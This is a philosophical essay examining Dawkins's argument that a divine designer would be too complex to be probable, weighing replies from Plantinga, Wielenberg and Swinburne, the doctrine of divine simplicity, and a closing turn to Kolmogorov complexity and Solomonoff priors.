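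This refutes the principle as a general rule, as the alien tractor example did. It would also refute Gage's softened version, since nobody thinks Neptune was a poor explanation. Simplicity is one merit among several, and it doesn't make up for a poor fit with the facts. Gage cites a list of such merits by Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, which also includes accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope and fruitfulness.

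The Neptune example helps the theist less than it seems to, however. The astronomers posited only a body with a certain mass and orbit, which takes a handful of numbers to describe. Neptune's atmosphere, climate and moons played no part in explaining the irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and a smooth ball of rock with the same mass and orbit would have explained them just as well. But a designer's knowledge and skill are what we cite when we say that somebody designed an eye or a universe, so if they are complex, their complexity is part of the explanation.

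Astronomers also knew of seven planets before they looked for an eighth. Whatever had made the others could presumably have made one more, so the complexity of planets was no reason to think Neptune improbable. Dawkins can accept the Neptune case and still say that God is different, because theists themselves hold that nothing made God.

Dawkins might object that God would be a new *kind* of thing, whereas Neptune was another planet. Dougherty and Gage reply that we already believe in minds, and that Dawkins himself defines God as a "super-human" intelligence, which sounds like a greater example of something familiar. They add that physicists posit superstrings and five-dimensional membranes, and that Newton's critics called gravity an "occult force" because it acted at a distance. These are fair examples of new kinds of thing, but scientists accepted gravity because of its successful predictions,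 and a new kind of mind would need the same support.

### Is a complex, unexplained being improbable?

Dawkins argues that a designer is improbable because something so complex is very unlikely to exist without an outside explanation. Plantinga grants for the sake of argument that God is complex, and asks why that should make God improbable. If materialism is true and everything ultimately consists of particles, he can see a reason, since it would be very surprising if particles had arranged themselves into something that knew everything. But materialism already implies that there is no God, so using it to argue against God would assume the conclusion.

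Thomas Nagel, an atheist, similarly objects, in a passage Wielenberg quotes, that nobody uses "God" to mean "a chance concatenation of atoms." The atheist post *Atheistic Teleological Arguments, Part 5* (2011) accepts Wielenberg's reconstruction of Dawkins's argument and concludes that the argument fails, using Dawkins's own criticism of Hoyle. It argues that Dawkins's calculation is irrelevant to a God who did not come about by chance, just as Hoyle's was irrelevant to natural selection, which is not chance.

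Dawkins reasons as though everything complex must come from design, gradual accumulation or luck. He calls natural selection the only ultimate alternative to chance that anyone has suggested. His list may well be complete for things that come into existence, but it doesn't cover a being that has no origin. Theists offer two accounts of such a being. Swinburne accepts the first, that God is eternal and has always existed. Plantinga gives the second, stronger account, that God exists necessarily.

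Plantinga argues that if God is a necessary being, then God exists in every possible world, meaning every way things could have been, so the probability that God exists is 1. He thinks that before Dawkins can call God improbable, Dawkins must show that there is no necessary being with God's attributes, and must do so without assuming materialism.

Dawkins is asking how confident a person should be, on the available evidence, that God exists. Probability in this sense can differ from the probability that something has given what must be true. For example, a decimal digit of pi that nobody has calculated either must be a 7 or cannot be, so in the latter sense the probability that it is a 7 is 1 or 0. Someone betting on the digit should still treat the probability as about one in ten. Similarly, if God would be a necessary being, the probability of God in the latter sense is 1 if God exists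 and 0 if not, which doesn't help anyone find out whether God exists.

In a reply to the philosopher Michael Tooley that Wielenberg quotes, Plantinga says it is necessarily true that God exists but that this "isn't self-evident to us". He is entitled to include necessity in the hypothesis he defends, and Dawkins must then argue against that hypothesis instead of one about a lucky accident. But including necessity does not make the hypothesis more likely to be true. Someone could define a unicorn as a necessary being, and we should not conclude that there is one. Dawkins needs an argument if he puts the probability that God exists near 0, as does anyone who puts it at 1.

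So Plantinga's reply works as a defence, because it shows that the odds against God being assembled by chance are not the odds against God existing. It does not give us the odds against God existing, and it is not clear how Dawkins could estimate them. We use laws of nature and facts about scrapyards to calculate the chance that a hurricane will build an airliner. *Playing fast and loose with complexity* argues that Dawkins's method of estimating probabilities fails for a being that creates the laws of nature, since no background laws would fix the chances.

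Law (2007), in *dawkins improbability argument*, raises a related doubt, drawing on the philosopher D. H. Mellor. Law suspects that the universe's having the laws it has is neither probable nor improbable, and he asks whether the same is true of God. If this holds for both, Dawkins's Boeing 747 argument fails because he cannot call God improbable. The fine-tuning argument also fails, since theists cannot call the constants of physics improbable and ask for a designer to explain them. Law notes that the inference from a watch to a watchmaker would survive, because it is improbable, given the laws of nature, that a watch would form by itself.

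Dawkins does not think that an improbable event is always unbelievable, either. In his 2006 essay he supposes that life begins on only one planet in a billion. With a billion billion planets in the universe, it would begin on a billion of them, and we would have to be on one of those. He accepts a large stroke of luck when there are many chances for it to happen. He would presumably say that God had only one chance. That answer makes sense if God's existence was an event that might or might not have happened at a given moment, but theists like Plantinga deny that it was.

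### Three Gods and Hume's objections to them

Wielenberg concludes that Dawkins has, at best, refuted the existence of a God hardly anyone believes in. He distinguishes three versions of the God hypothesis, all of which posit a superhuman intelligence that created the universe and has no external explanation. They differ on whether this being could have failed to exist and whether it is complex.

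Dawkins attacks a version of the God hypothesis in which God is physical, complex and contingent, meaning that God might not have existed. Wielenberg thinks the Boeing 747 argument may succeed against this God, whose great complexity would be unexplained. Philo's demand for a cause also applies to such a God. But Wielenberg says that no clear-thinking Jew, Christian or Muslim accepts this hypothesis.

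Dawkins has endorsed the biologist P. Z. Myers's reply to the charge that Dawkins ignored serious theology. Myers imagined a courtier who scolds the child who says the emperor has no clothes for not having read the learned literature about the emperor's boots and hat. His point is that nobody needs to study the details of something that does not exist. Wielenberg answers that arguing against a hypothesis requires knowing what it is. A critic who says that God is probably a very complicated accident has got the hypothesis wrong, and one can see that without reading about other parts of theology.

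In the second version, God is still complex but is not physical and exists necessarily. Since this God did not come about by chance, the argument from improbability fails. Hume's Cleanthes raises another objection in Part IX when he asks why the material universe could not exist necessarily. For all we know, he says, matter has some quality that, if we understood it, would make its non-existence look as contradictory as "that twice two is five". A theist who says that God's nature contains such a quality cannot say what it is, and so has little basis for denying that matter has it.

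Wielenberg turns this into an argument that the second God is unnecessary. He compares two suppositions, that a complex God exists necessarily and made a contingent universe, and that the universe itself exists necessarily. If both account for the universe equally well, the second is more reasonable to believe because it is simpler. Cleanthes is only testing the idea of a necessary being and does not claim that the universe is one. If the argument succeeds, it removes one reason for thinking that God exists, but God may still exist.

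It is hard to call the universe necessary when the things in it come and go. Wielenberg suggests thinking of the universe as a single four-dimensional object, with time as one of its dimensions. A mayfly lives for only a day, but on this view its life on that day is a fixed feature of the whole, and the whole could not have been different. We can imagine it being different, but we can also imagine that there is no God, so a believer in a necessary God has to say that imagination is a poor guide to what is possible.

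The drawback is that nothing could have gone otherwise. If the whole four-dimensional universe is necessary, you could not have had tea this morning instead of coffee. Wielenberg allows that human free will would introduce some contingency if it leaves the future open, but he replies that the complex things that existed before humans could still be necessary. Even so, many people will find it easier to believe in one necessary thing they know little about than to believe that every pebble necessarily lies where it does. That is a reason to prefer God, though it does not make God's necessity any easier to understand.

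A theist can avoid the comparison by holding that only something without any complexity could exist necessarily. In this third version, God is necessary and simple. Aquinas argued for God's simplicity from the premise that different things do not unite unless something causes them to. Whatever has parts therefore has a cause, so if God has no cause, God has no parts. The material universe has parts, so if Aquinas is right, it cannot be the necessary being that Cleanthes suggested.

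"Parts" here covers much more than pieces of a body. According to the doctrine of divine simplicity, God has no parts and no distinct properties. God is identical with God's power and with God's knowledge, so the two are identical with each other. A person, by contrast, has strength and a good memory as separate properties. The same identity holds for God's essence and existence. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff observes that medieval Jewish, Christian and Muslim thinkers all gave the doctrine great prominence, partly because so much else follows from it. A God without parts would also be immaterial, eternal and unable to change.

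If the doctrine of divine simplicity is true, a designer need not be as complex as its product, and the Boeing 747 argument fails at its second step. Plantinga's first reply to Dawkins is that, according to classical theology, "God is simple, not complex". He points out that the idea is Protestant as well as Catholic, since the Belgic Confession calls God a single and simple spiritual being. Dawkins knows of the doctrine but answers it mainly by repeating that a being with God's powers could not be simple. Wielenberg complains that Dawkins prefers Ward's indivisible but internally complex God to Aquinas's without giving a reason.

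A referee suggested to Wielenberg that God's mind might be simple while its ideas were complex. He thinks this brings back the problem of the second version. An omniscient God knows all the real numbers, so God has either infinitely many ideas, one for each number, or a single idea of infinite complexity. If God exists necessarily and is necessarily omniscient, then something complex exists necessarily, and Cleanthes can again ask why that complex thing should not be the universe. To avoid this objection, a theist has to hold that God's thoughts are simple too.

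In Part IV, Hume has Cleanthes object to this too. Cleanthes says that a mind whose acts, feelings and ideas are not distinct and successive "has no thought, no reason, no will, no sentiment, no love, no hatred", and concludes that it is no mind at all. To think about how to make a world, a mind seems to need at least two ideas, one of the world and one of some way it could have been different. A wholly simple mind cannot change, so it never moves from one idea to the other, and because it contains no distinctions, it cannot hold them apart either.

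Defenders of the doctrine deny that a simple God must be intelligible to us. In a book replying to Dawkins, the theologian Crean says that the better a knower is, the simpler its way of knowing. A dog can sense individual trees but cannot imagine how anyone could think of "a million oak trees" as a single object. Crean says we should expect to understand God's knowledge about as well as a dog understands its owner's. Wielenberg agrees that we have little reason to think reality is limited to what humans can understand, so the obscurity of a simple God does not show that no such God exists.

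But the obscurity matters if we posited God to explain something. We understand explanation by design because we know what it is to want a result, compare ways of getting it and choose one. If the designer has no distinct thoughts and makes no comparisons, it is hard to say what remains of design. Cleanthes asks Demea how a believer in an incomprehensible God differs from a sceptic who says the first cause is unknown. Wielenberg worries that the third hypothesis may amount to saying that some necessary, simple, largely incomprehensible "something-or-other" made the universe, a claim that some atheists would have little reason to reject.

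God's choice raises another problem. If God's decision to create this universe is identical with God, and God could not have been different, it seems that the decision could not have been different either. The universe would then be as necessary as Cleanthes imagined. A defender can answer that a simple God, exactly the same in every respect, could have produced another universe or none, so that the difference lies wholly in what God produces. This preserves God's freedom but weakens the explanation, because if everything in God would have been the same whichever universe existed, nothing in God explains why this one does.

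## Swinburne's case that God is a simple hypothesis

Swinburne believes in a God who lives through time, holds beliefs and acts on them. This God makes choices, so Swinburne can say that the universe exists because God chose it. His argument does not rely on the doctrine of divine simplicity. When he calls God simple, he mainly means that the hypothesis that such a person exists is simple in the way good scientific theories are. He thinks this simplicity makes the hypothesis more likely to be true.

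### What the prior depends on

Swinburne (2010), in *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe*, judges an explanation by four criteria. The evidence should be probable if the explanation is true and improbable if it is false. The explanation should fit our background evidence, which is what we have reason to believe about related subjects. It should be simple. It should have a small scope, because the more it claims about the world, the more likely it is to be wrong somewhere.

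A detective can check a theory about a burglary against what she knows about burglars. But a hypothesis about why there is a universe covers everything, so there is no related subject to check it against. Swinburne concludes that its prior probability depends only on its simplicity and scope. He takes theism and its rivals to have equal scope, since they all try to explain the whole universe. If two of them predict the evidence equally well, the simpler one is more probable.

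To show that simplicity is a guide to truth, Swinburne imagines finding three pages in an ancient library, in similar handwriting, that seem to continue a single philosophical argument. One person may have written them all. Or three philosophers with similar handwriting may each have thought of the same argument and written it down, with only the first page of one copy, the middle page of another and the last page of the third surviving. Both explanations would lead us to expect these pages, but nobody would believe the second. Similarly, General Relativity has a possible rival that fits every observation to date but switches to different equations tomorrow. If simplicity were no evidence of truth, we would have no reason to expect the familiar equations to go on working.

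Swinburne counts a hypothesis as simpler if it posits:

- fewer things, and fewer kinds of thing
- fewer properties, and fewer kinds of property
- properties that are easier to observe
- fewer laws, with simpler mathematics

Swinburne's preference for observable properties rules out some odd descriptions. Every emerald anyone has seen is green, but it is also "grue", if that word means green before 2050 and blue afterwards. Swinburne prefers "all emeralds are green" because we can see that a thing is green without knowing the date. In mathematics, he treats one relation as simpler than another if we can understand the first without the second, but not the second without the first. Multiplication is simpler than raising a number to a power, because we define powers by multiplication. He would also choose a law on which gravity weakens with the square of the distance over one whose exponent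 differs from 2 only after many decimal places, when our measurements fit both.

Swinburne claims only that God has a much higher prior probability than any rival explanation of the universe. In *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God*, Swinburne (2011) says that before we look at the evidence, the most probable thing is that nothing exists at all. When the philosopher Jeremy Gwiazda asked what numbers would yield his conclusion, Swinburne suggested a prior of 0.01 for God, 0.0005 for the best rival and 0.00001 for the next. He gave the general features of our universe a likelihood of 1/2 if God exists and 1 on each rival. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.005 for God and 0.00051 for the two rivals together, so God has a probability of about 0.91. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how much the argument needs simplicity. The evidence is twice as likely on either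 rival as it is if God exists, and God still comes out more probable because his prior is twenty times the best rival's.

Quentin Smith (1998), in *Swinburne’s explanation of the universe*, doubts that background evidence can be set aside. Such evidence includes general laws as well as facts about neighbouring subjects, and we know in general that every mental event anyone has observed depends on events in a brain. Smith thinks this counts heavily against a mind with no brain. Like Dawkins's evidence from brains and computers, this evidence comes only from physical minds, but Swinburne also relies on our experience of people to make God intelligible. In a debate with Dawkins in 2023, he said that we already have the model of a person who acts on beliefs and desires, and need only enlarge it. If our experience of people can support the hypothesis, the dependence of their minds on brains should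 count against it, though how much is hard to say.

### Building the simplest person

As in 1968, Swinburne separates scientific explanation from explanation by a person's choice, but he now sets out what each involves. We explain inanimate events by citing things, their powers and their "liabilities", which are dispositions to use those powers in certain circumstances. Iron expands because it has the power to expand and a liability to do so when hot. We explain actions by citing people, their powers, their beliefs and their purposes. A speaker's hand goes up because she can raise it, wants the audience's attention and believes raising her hand will get it.

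If a person made the universe, we can ask what the simplest such person would be like. Any person must live for some time, have some power, hold some true beliefs and have some way of choosing. All of these come in degrees, and Swinburne sets each to its limit. His simplest person lives for ever, can do anything logically possible, knows everything that is compatible with this and is perfectly free, meaning that no non-rational desire influences what the person chooses. Someone who knows she should get up but stays in bed because it is warm is not perfectly free.

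Swinburne derives God's goodness from the other attributes, so it is not a further assumption. He holds that anyone who believes an action is good has some inclination to do it, and that the inclination is stronger the better the action seems. People act badly because other desires compete with this inclination. God has no competing desires and so tries to do whatever seems best. God knows all the basic moral truths, so these beliefs about what is best are correct, and God has the power to act on them. God will therefore do the best action if there is one. If several are equally best, God will do one of them, and if there is a better action for every good one, God will do something good.

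Swinburne derives the remaining attributes more quickly. An omnipotent being is the creator of everything else, because nothing else could exist unless that being made it or allowed it to. It is present everywhere in the sense that it can act and learn anywhere without using anything in between, so it does not need a body. Swinburne's God therefore has a single essential property, everlasting omnipotence, and lacks non-rational desires. He says this is close to what later medieval theologians meant by God's simplicity, but not quite the same. He agrees with them that God has no parts, but he derives the other attributes from omnipotence instead of identifying them all with God.

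Swinburne then asks whether an inanimate cause could explain the universe more simply. He argues that a single particle from which everything came would need the power to produce a good universe, a liability always to use that power, and a further power to stop other things from producing bad results. If the particle still existed, it would need a location, so its effects would have to differ from place to place. God needs no extra liability, since knowing what is good is enough to move God to do it. Swinburne calls this the primary reason God is simpler than any inanimate cause.

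Swinburne's argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that moral beliefs move people to act by themselves. Hume denied this because he thought reason alone never moves anyone. Someone who agrees with Hume will say that a person with no non-rational desires would do nothing, or that Swinburne has given God a desire for the good without counting it when he judges how simple God is. On that view, God and the particle are more alike than Swinburne allows, since each needs a disposition to produce good things. An omnipotent person who wants to produce bad things would also be as easy to describe as God, so Swinburne could no longer call that person more complicated.

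### Are unlimited powers simpler than limited ones?

Swinburne has long held that it is simpler to attribute an infinite degree of a property to something than a large finite degree. For example, he considers it simpler to suppose that a particle has infinite velocity than that it has some particular high speed. Medieval scientists thought light travelled infinitely fast, and Newton thought the same of gravity, although the evidence would have fitted a very high finite speed about equally well.

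Miller (2015), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, defends Swinburne's conclusion but concedes several objections to this argument for it. Swinburne argues that infinity is simpler than a googolplex, an enormous finite number, because we can understand infinity without understanding a googolplex, but the reverse is also true. His historical evidence is also open to doubt. Gwiazda notes that many people rejected an infinite speed for light when the evidence allowed for one, and the philosopher Herman Philipse says that Descartes accepted it because he thought of light as a kind of pressure.

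"Infinite" may also mean different things in physics and theology. Light with infinite speed would reach the Earth the instant it left the Sun. People who call God infinitely good mean that nothing could be better than God. As Smith points out, they don't mean that God's goodness is instantaneous or that God performs an infinite number of good acts. A scientist's willingness to posit an instantaneous effect therefore does not show that having the greatest possible goodness or power is simple.

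In the 2023 debate, Swinburne said instead that God's power has *zero limits*, and that zero is a simple number. This avoids the difficulties about infinity, but one can make many quantities look simple by choosing what to measure. Miller compares the problem to estimating the size of factory-made cubes with sides between 0 and 1 centimetre long. If we treat all lengths as equally probable, half of the cubes should have sides shorter than half a centimetre, but if we treat all face areas as equally probable, only a quarter should. A prior based on God's lack of limits may likewise differ from one based on God's power, and power seems the more natural thing to measure.

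Miller's own argument appeals to the absence of exceptions rather than to infinity. Our observations are almost equally probable whether all protons have the same charge or all but one do, because there are so many protons that we would almost certainly never have observed the exception. But scientists believe that all protons have the same charge, so they must be giving that hypothesis a much higher prior. The exception could be any proton, so there are as many one-exception hypotheses as there are protons. Scientists consider the exceptionless law more probable than all of these together. Miller thinks we should similarly give a God who can do everything a much higher prior than a God who can do everything except scratch his left ear.

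This also answers the philosopher Mark Wynn's objection that some finite designer is more probable than an infinite one, even if each particular finite designer is less probable, because there is only one way to have every power but countless ways to have less. If that reasoning were sound, we should also expect to find a proton somewhere that differs from the rest.

The argument works well against gods with arbitrary gaps in their powers, but less well against a god limited to certain kinds of action. Swinburne's own example of a more complicated god is one who can rearrange matter but cannot create it. The claim that this god can arrange matter in any way also has no exceptions, and someone who thinks that matter has always existed might not find the restriction arbitrary. Miller can't object to the restriction merely for being one, because he has to allow some restrictions on Swinburne's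 God.

Gwiazda draws attention to these restrictions in *Richard Swinburne's argument to the simplicity of God via the infinite* (2009). He notes that Swinburne writes in one book that nobody could be both omniscient and perfectly free, and in another that God is both. The books are consistent because Swinburne's God does not know in advance how God will freely choose. But this limits God's knowledge, and Gwiazda thinks that, on Swinburne's account, a being is simple with respect to a property only if it has that property to an infinite degree. It does not help to say that God knows as much as logic permits because, as Gwiazda remarks, one could easily devise logical constraints that would leave a person with any level of power.

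Swinburne replied that year in *How the Divine Properties Fit Together*, where he emphasized the idea that God's attributes amount to one property, "pure, limitless, intentional power". In his 2010 paper he tries to show that this power entails all the knowledge God needs. For example, God must know that there have been two world wars to have the option of starting a third, and must know that there is a prime number greater than seven to have the option of making that many planets. On this argument, omnipotence requires knowledge of the whole past and of all necessary truths. Swinburne says that complete knowledge of the future would make God more complicated, because something would have to settle God's choice in advance even when no option is best, and it could only be a desire that God had for no reason.

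He concedes that this restricted knowledge is not the simplest kind of knowledge. But if it follows from omnipotence, he does not have to add it to the hypothesis, and a simple hypothesis can have complicated consequences. That seems a good answer to Gwiazda as long as omnipotence is simple. Miller adds that a restriction makes a hypothesis more complicated only if the restriction has no good explanation, and that God's freedom explains this one.

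### Counting acts and properties

Swinburne argues that theism is simpler than materialism because it posits one cause of the universe instead of an immense number. Smith replies that God's existence alone does not produce a universe, since God could exist and create nothing. The universe exists because of God's acts of creation, and Smith thinks each thing or event God creates must have its own act. Theism would then need as many divine acts as materialism has causes, and it would have more causes in total because theists also believe in the powers of material things.

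Swinburne's account of purposes suggests an answer. If someone writes the first chapter of a book and then the second, we usually suppose that she has a single purpose, to write the book. God might likewise intend, in a single act, that electrons exist and all behave alike. Smith's objection is harder to answer for details that do not follow from a general plan. In any case, God's existence does not guarantee a universe, so Swinburne has to estimate the probability that God would make one.

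Swinburne judges a hypothesis's simplicity partly by the number of properties it posits. In *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism* (*European Journal for Philosophy of Religion*, 2011), Langtry argues that we have no workable way to count them. One example is the hypothesis that a tablet contains aspirin, which is an acid, a drug and a painkiller. If we count only the properties that the hypothesis mentions, the total changes when we replace "aspirin" with "acetylsalicylic acid". If we count every property that appears in anything the hypothesis entails, theism becomes absurdly complicated. Theism entails that God could prevent there being any tennis players or unicorns, so it would posit the properties of being a tennis player and being a unicorn.

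Swinburne told Langtry that he rejects the rule that leads to this result. Langtry then asks why a property should affect a hypothesis's probability if we mention it, but not if it follows from what we mention. Whether a tablet contains aspirin does not depend on how we phrase the suggestion.

One could try to avoid counting God's attributes by proposing that he has a single property, pure limitless intentional power. Langtry grants, for the sake of argument, that necessarily a being has this property if and only if it has all the traditional attributes. Swinburne infers from the simple-sounding phrase that the long list of attributes describes something simple. But the list sounds complicated, so one could equally infer that the phrase names a complicated property. Langtry finds no convincing reason to prefer Swinburne's inference, and he leaves open whether theism is simple.

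Despite these objections, we can judge that one author is a simpler hypothesis than three without a complete theory of how to count properties. The three-philosophers case is easy because both hypotheses posit the same kind of thing in different numbers. But God and a first particle are so unlike each other that which one counts as simpler depends on the method of counting.

### The exchanges with Dawkins

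Dawkins reviewed Swinburne's short book *Is There a God?* for *The Sunday Times* in 1996. The review, which Why Evolution Is True's *Richard Dawkins on the “simplicity” of God* (2023) quotes at length, focuses on Swinburne's argument about electrons. Swinburne thinks it would be an enormous coincidence for billions of electrons to have the same powers, and to keep them from one moment to the next, unless something made them do so. Dawkins instead regards identical electrons as the simple case, and would look for a special explanation if they all differed. He finds it absurd to call God simple for being a single substance when this God keeps "a billion fingers on a billion electrons". At the end of the review, reprinted in *Dawkins On Swinburne* (1996), he adds that God must also keep deciding not to cure people's cancers.

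Dawkins and Swinburne met again in June 2023 at the Royal Institution in London, in a discussion released as The Panpsycast's *Episode 120 (Part I of II)*. According to Podchaser's transcript, Dawkins repeated his objection that a God who controls every particle cannot be simple. Swinburne replied that a single particle affects other particles all over the universe through gravity. He makes the same comparison in his 2010 paper, arguing that scientists rightly considered Newton's theory simple even though it holds that every particle attracts every other body, however distant.

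This is a good reply if Dawkins is arguing only that God has too many effects to be simple. A Newtonian particle has endless effects, but it produces them all by one rule that depends only on mass and distance. A God who keeps every electron the same might work similarly. But Dawkins went on to ask whether God can read the thoughts of eight billion people, and Swinburne said yes. To answer one person's prayer and not another's, God has to tell them apart and respond to each differently, which a particle does not do.

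Another panellist suggested that a single cause need not be simple. If we found peaches all over the floor, we would suppose that one person had put them there, even though people are complicated. Dawkins answered that Swinburne uses simplicity as an argument *for* God, so he needs God to be a simple explanation, not just a single one. Swinburne agreed that he was proposing God as a simple explanation. He said a mind is unified in a way a brain is not. When someone hears a sound and sees a light, he argued, it is not one part of her that hears and another that sees.

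In his paper, Swinburne compares God's knowledge to what we learn by looking out of a window. At a glance we acquire innumerable beliefs about what is there and where it is, without putting them into words or holding them as separate items. God's awareness of the whole universe might likewise be a single state. But a single state can contain a great deal of detail. A photograph of a forest and a photograph of a blank wall are each one image, but the forest takes much longer to describe.

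After the debate, in *Whatever "Divine Simplicity" means to Theologians*, Dawkins argued that Swinburne uses "simplicity" in the scientific sense, whatever other theologians mean by it, and that this ruins his argument. Dawkins defines a thing's complexity as the smallest number of words, or more strictly bits, needed to describe it. By this measure, a centipede is simpler than a lobster, because most of its segments are alike, so one can describe a single segment and say "repeat". Most of a lobster's segments differ, so a book on its anatomy would be longer.

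Dawkins is right about what Swinburne means by "simple". Swinburne says that he uses the same criteria as scientists, historians and detectives, so he cannot reply that he means it in a special theological sense. It is less clear that he fails by Dawkins's standard. "A person who lives for ever, can do anything logically possible and has no non-rational desires" is a short description, but it describes only the hypothesis. Dawkins would want a longer description of the being itself, including all the physics, mathematics and private thoughts that God knows.

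As Langtry points out, theism could be a simple hypothesis even if God were not a simple being. The prior is assigned to the hypothesis, so Dawkins cannot lower it just by pointing out how much God would know. He would have to show that words in the short description, such as "person" and "can do", take many bits to define. Swinburne treats these words as simple because nothing is more familiar to us than power, belief and choice, but familiar ideas may still need long definitions.

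Swinburne said in the debate that, without God, we should expect different pieces of matter to behave in entirely different ways. Dawkins's measure clearly favours Dawkins on electrons, since we can describe one electron and say "repeat". Miller's argument about protons also favours Dawkins. If scientists are right to give a law without exceptions a much higher prior than all its rivals with exceptions, it was never very improbable that matter would be uniform.

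He might defend this with a claim from his 2011 reply to Gwiazda, that the prior probability of a lower-level hypothesis depends partly on how well some simple higher-level hypothesis would explain it. Uniform protons could then be probable in advance because God would be likely to make them uniform. An atheist can say that a simple law of nature would explain them as well. Swinburne disagrees because he thinks that a law only summarizes what each particle has the power and liability to do, and so can't explain the coincidence. Other philosophers, including David Armstrong and Michael Tooley, think that laws are real connections between properties that determine how things behave. If they are right, one law can explain billions of identical protons without God. The argument about electrons therefore depends on what laws of nature are, and neither man's measure of simplicity can settle that.

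### Would a simple person make this world?

Swinburne's 1968 paper gave little reason to expect a designer to choose orderly laws, but his later argument supplies one. God is good and therefore wants to create good things. God already has most of what is good about humans, such as reason and knowledge, to a far greater degree. But humans can choose between good and evil, a choice God never faces because he has no inclination to do evil. Swinburne concludes that humans are good in a way that nothing else is, including God, and that God would quite probably make some.

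Humans can make a difference to one another only if they have bodies and live in a predictable world. A farmer who sets fire to a field has to know whether fire destroys crops or helps them grow. Swinburne thinks this requires a world with many things of a few kinds, all obeying simple laws. His account of God's character therefore lets us work out what kind of world to expect, so Philo could not accuse him of merely crediting God with a world-making faculty.

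But Swinburne may need to assume that God wants humans. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that a simple hypothesis may need complicated additions before it explains anything. Miller replies that Bayes' rule already accounts for this. If the hypothesis makes the additional assumption improbable, and the evidence is improbable without that assumption, then the evidence is improbable on the hypothesis. Swinburne rejects what may be the simplest hypothesis of all, that nothing exists, because it is incompatible with the evidence.

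Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance that God would want creatures like us. Suppose also that a universe like ours would be certain if God wanted them and would have a probability of 1 per cent if not. The likelihood of our universe given God is then about 0.06. If we replace the 1/2 in Swinburne's illustration with this figure and keep his priors, the probability of God falls from 0.91 to about 0.54. We could instead make God's desire for humans part of the hypothesis, which would raise the likelihood to 1, but we would then have to multiply the prior by 0.05, so God's existence would be no more probable.

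Swinburne avoids the extra assumption if God's goodness makes humans probable. For that, the freedom to do evil must be worth creating despite the harm people do with it. He regards basic moral truths as necessary, so if this claim is one of them, it adds nothing improbable to the hypothesis. But we may be unsure whether it is true, and our estimate of the likelihood should reflect that doubt. Someone who thinks a good God would be content to make happy creatures who never do wrong will put the likelihood far below 1/2.

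God's goodness also leaves many things unpredictable, such as which way Uranus rotates and how many planets have life. Swinburne says that it would have been just as good for God to make Uranus rotate in the opposite direction, and that however many planets with living things God makes, it would be better to make one more. This unpredictability does not weaken his argument, which concerns only the most general features of the universe.

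Suffering is more troublesome, because Swinburne includes it among those features. He told the audience in 2023 that suffering either results from bad human choices or gives people the opportunity to respond well, and even to become saints. In his 2010 paper he adds that a universe with as much suffering as ours would probably be good overall only if its creator suffered too, because he thinks a good God would share the suffering. One must accept these further moral claims before agreeing that God would probably make this world. Ostrowick (2017), in a thesis on Swinburne's argument, considers how well theism explains the universe even if God is not simple, and finds no good reason to think it does better than its competitors.

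## Measuring a designer hypothesis by the length of its description

Dawkins measures a thing's complexity by the number of bits needed to describe it, and Swinburne can describe his God in one English sentence. We need a common language to compare the lengths of descriptions, because a sentence is short only for readers who already know what its words mean. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded in the 1960s, uses computer programs as descriptions. A computer has no built-in notion of a person or a purpose, so a program that relies on either must define it.

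### Short programs and long outputs

Let x be a string of bits, such as an encoded picture or a record of everything a learner has observed. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of "01" repeated 32 times, a string that takes only a few words to describe. A string with no pattern has no description much shorter than itself.

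A short program can produce a string that looks random. For example, writing down the first million decimal digits of pi takes about 3.3 million bits, but a program that calculates them and then stops needs only a few thousand. We can make it produce a billion digits instead by changing one number in the program. Stating a number n takes roughly log₂ n bits, so this change makes the program only about ten bits longer.

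Such strings are rare. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

Random strings therefore have the highest Kolmogorov complexity, as *Organized Complexity* (2016) points out. This is awkward for Dawkins, who wants to call an airliner complex but not a scrap heap. Describing a scrap heap exactly, down to the angle of every bent panel, could easily take more bits than describing an airliner built from standard parts. So the measure he used against Swinburne in 2023 differs from the one he defined in *The Blind Watchmaker*. Later work, which Grünwald and Vitányi describe in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008), comes closer to what Dawkins needs by separating the "structural" information in a string from the random information.

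### From lengths to probabilities

To turn program lengths into prior probabilities, imagine choosing a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular ten-bit program comes up with probability 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the probability. Solomonoff's universal prior gives x the probability that a program chosen in this way produces an output beginning with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over every program p whose output begins with x

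Strictly, the sum leaves out any program that merely adds unused bits to a shorter one. The shortest programs contribute most, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)), but longer programs still count. Hutter connects including them with the ancient philosopher Epicurus's teaching that we should keep every explanation that fits the observations. To predict the next bit, a learner compares the probability of x followed by 0 with that of x followed by 1.

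In another version, programs output probabilities instead of definite strings. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Occam's Razor*, prefers this version and illustrates it with a coin that lands HTTHHT. The result is 64 times more probable if someone fixed the coin to land exactly that way than if the coin is fair. But the program for the fixed coin needs six more bits to store the sequence, which makes its prior 64 times smaller and cancels the advantage.

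If a hypothesis gives the data likelihood L, describing the data takes −log₂ L bits on top of the length of the hypothesis. Comparing the total lengths for two hypotheses is the same as using the odds form of Bayes' rule, except that we add bits instead of multiplying probabilities. For example, five puzzles that arrive from easiest to hardest have a likelihood of 1/120 if their order is random, so describing the order takes about seven bits. A mechanical counter predicts the order with certainty, so the learner should prefer that hypothesis if describing the counter takes fewer than seven extra bits.

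A hypothesis that predicts nothing doesn't shorten the description of the data. Yudkowsky uses the novelist Robert Heinlein's joke that the simplest explanation of anything is "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." If we tell a friend that the witch produced the sequence 0101010101, we still have to spell out the sequence, so blaming her only makes the message longer. Philo makes the same point when he complains about purgative faculties. A designer hypothesis shortens the whole message only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the length of the hypothesis itself.

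### Must the designer contain the world's information?

Dawkins claims that a designer must be at least as complex as what it designs. With Kolmogorov complexity, we can prove something close to this. Let x be a description of the world and d a description of its designer. Write K(x|d) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives d as an input. Then

K(x) ≤ K(d) + K(x|d) + c

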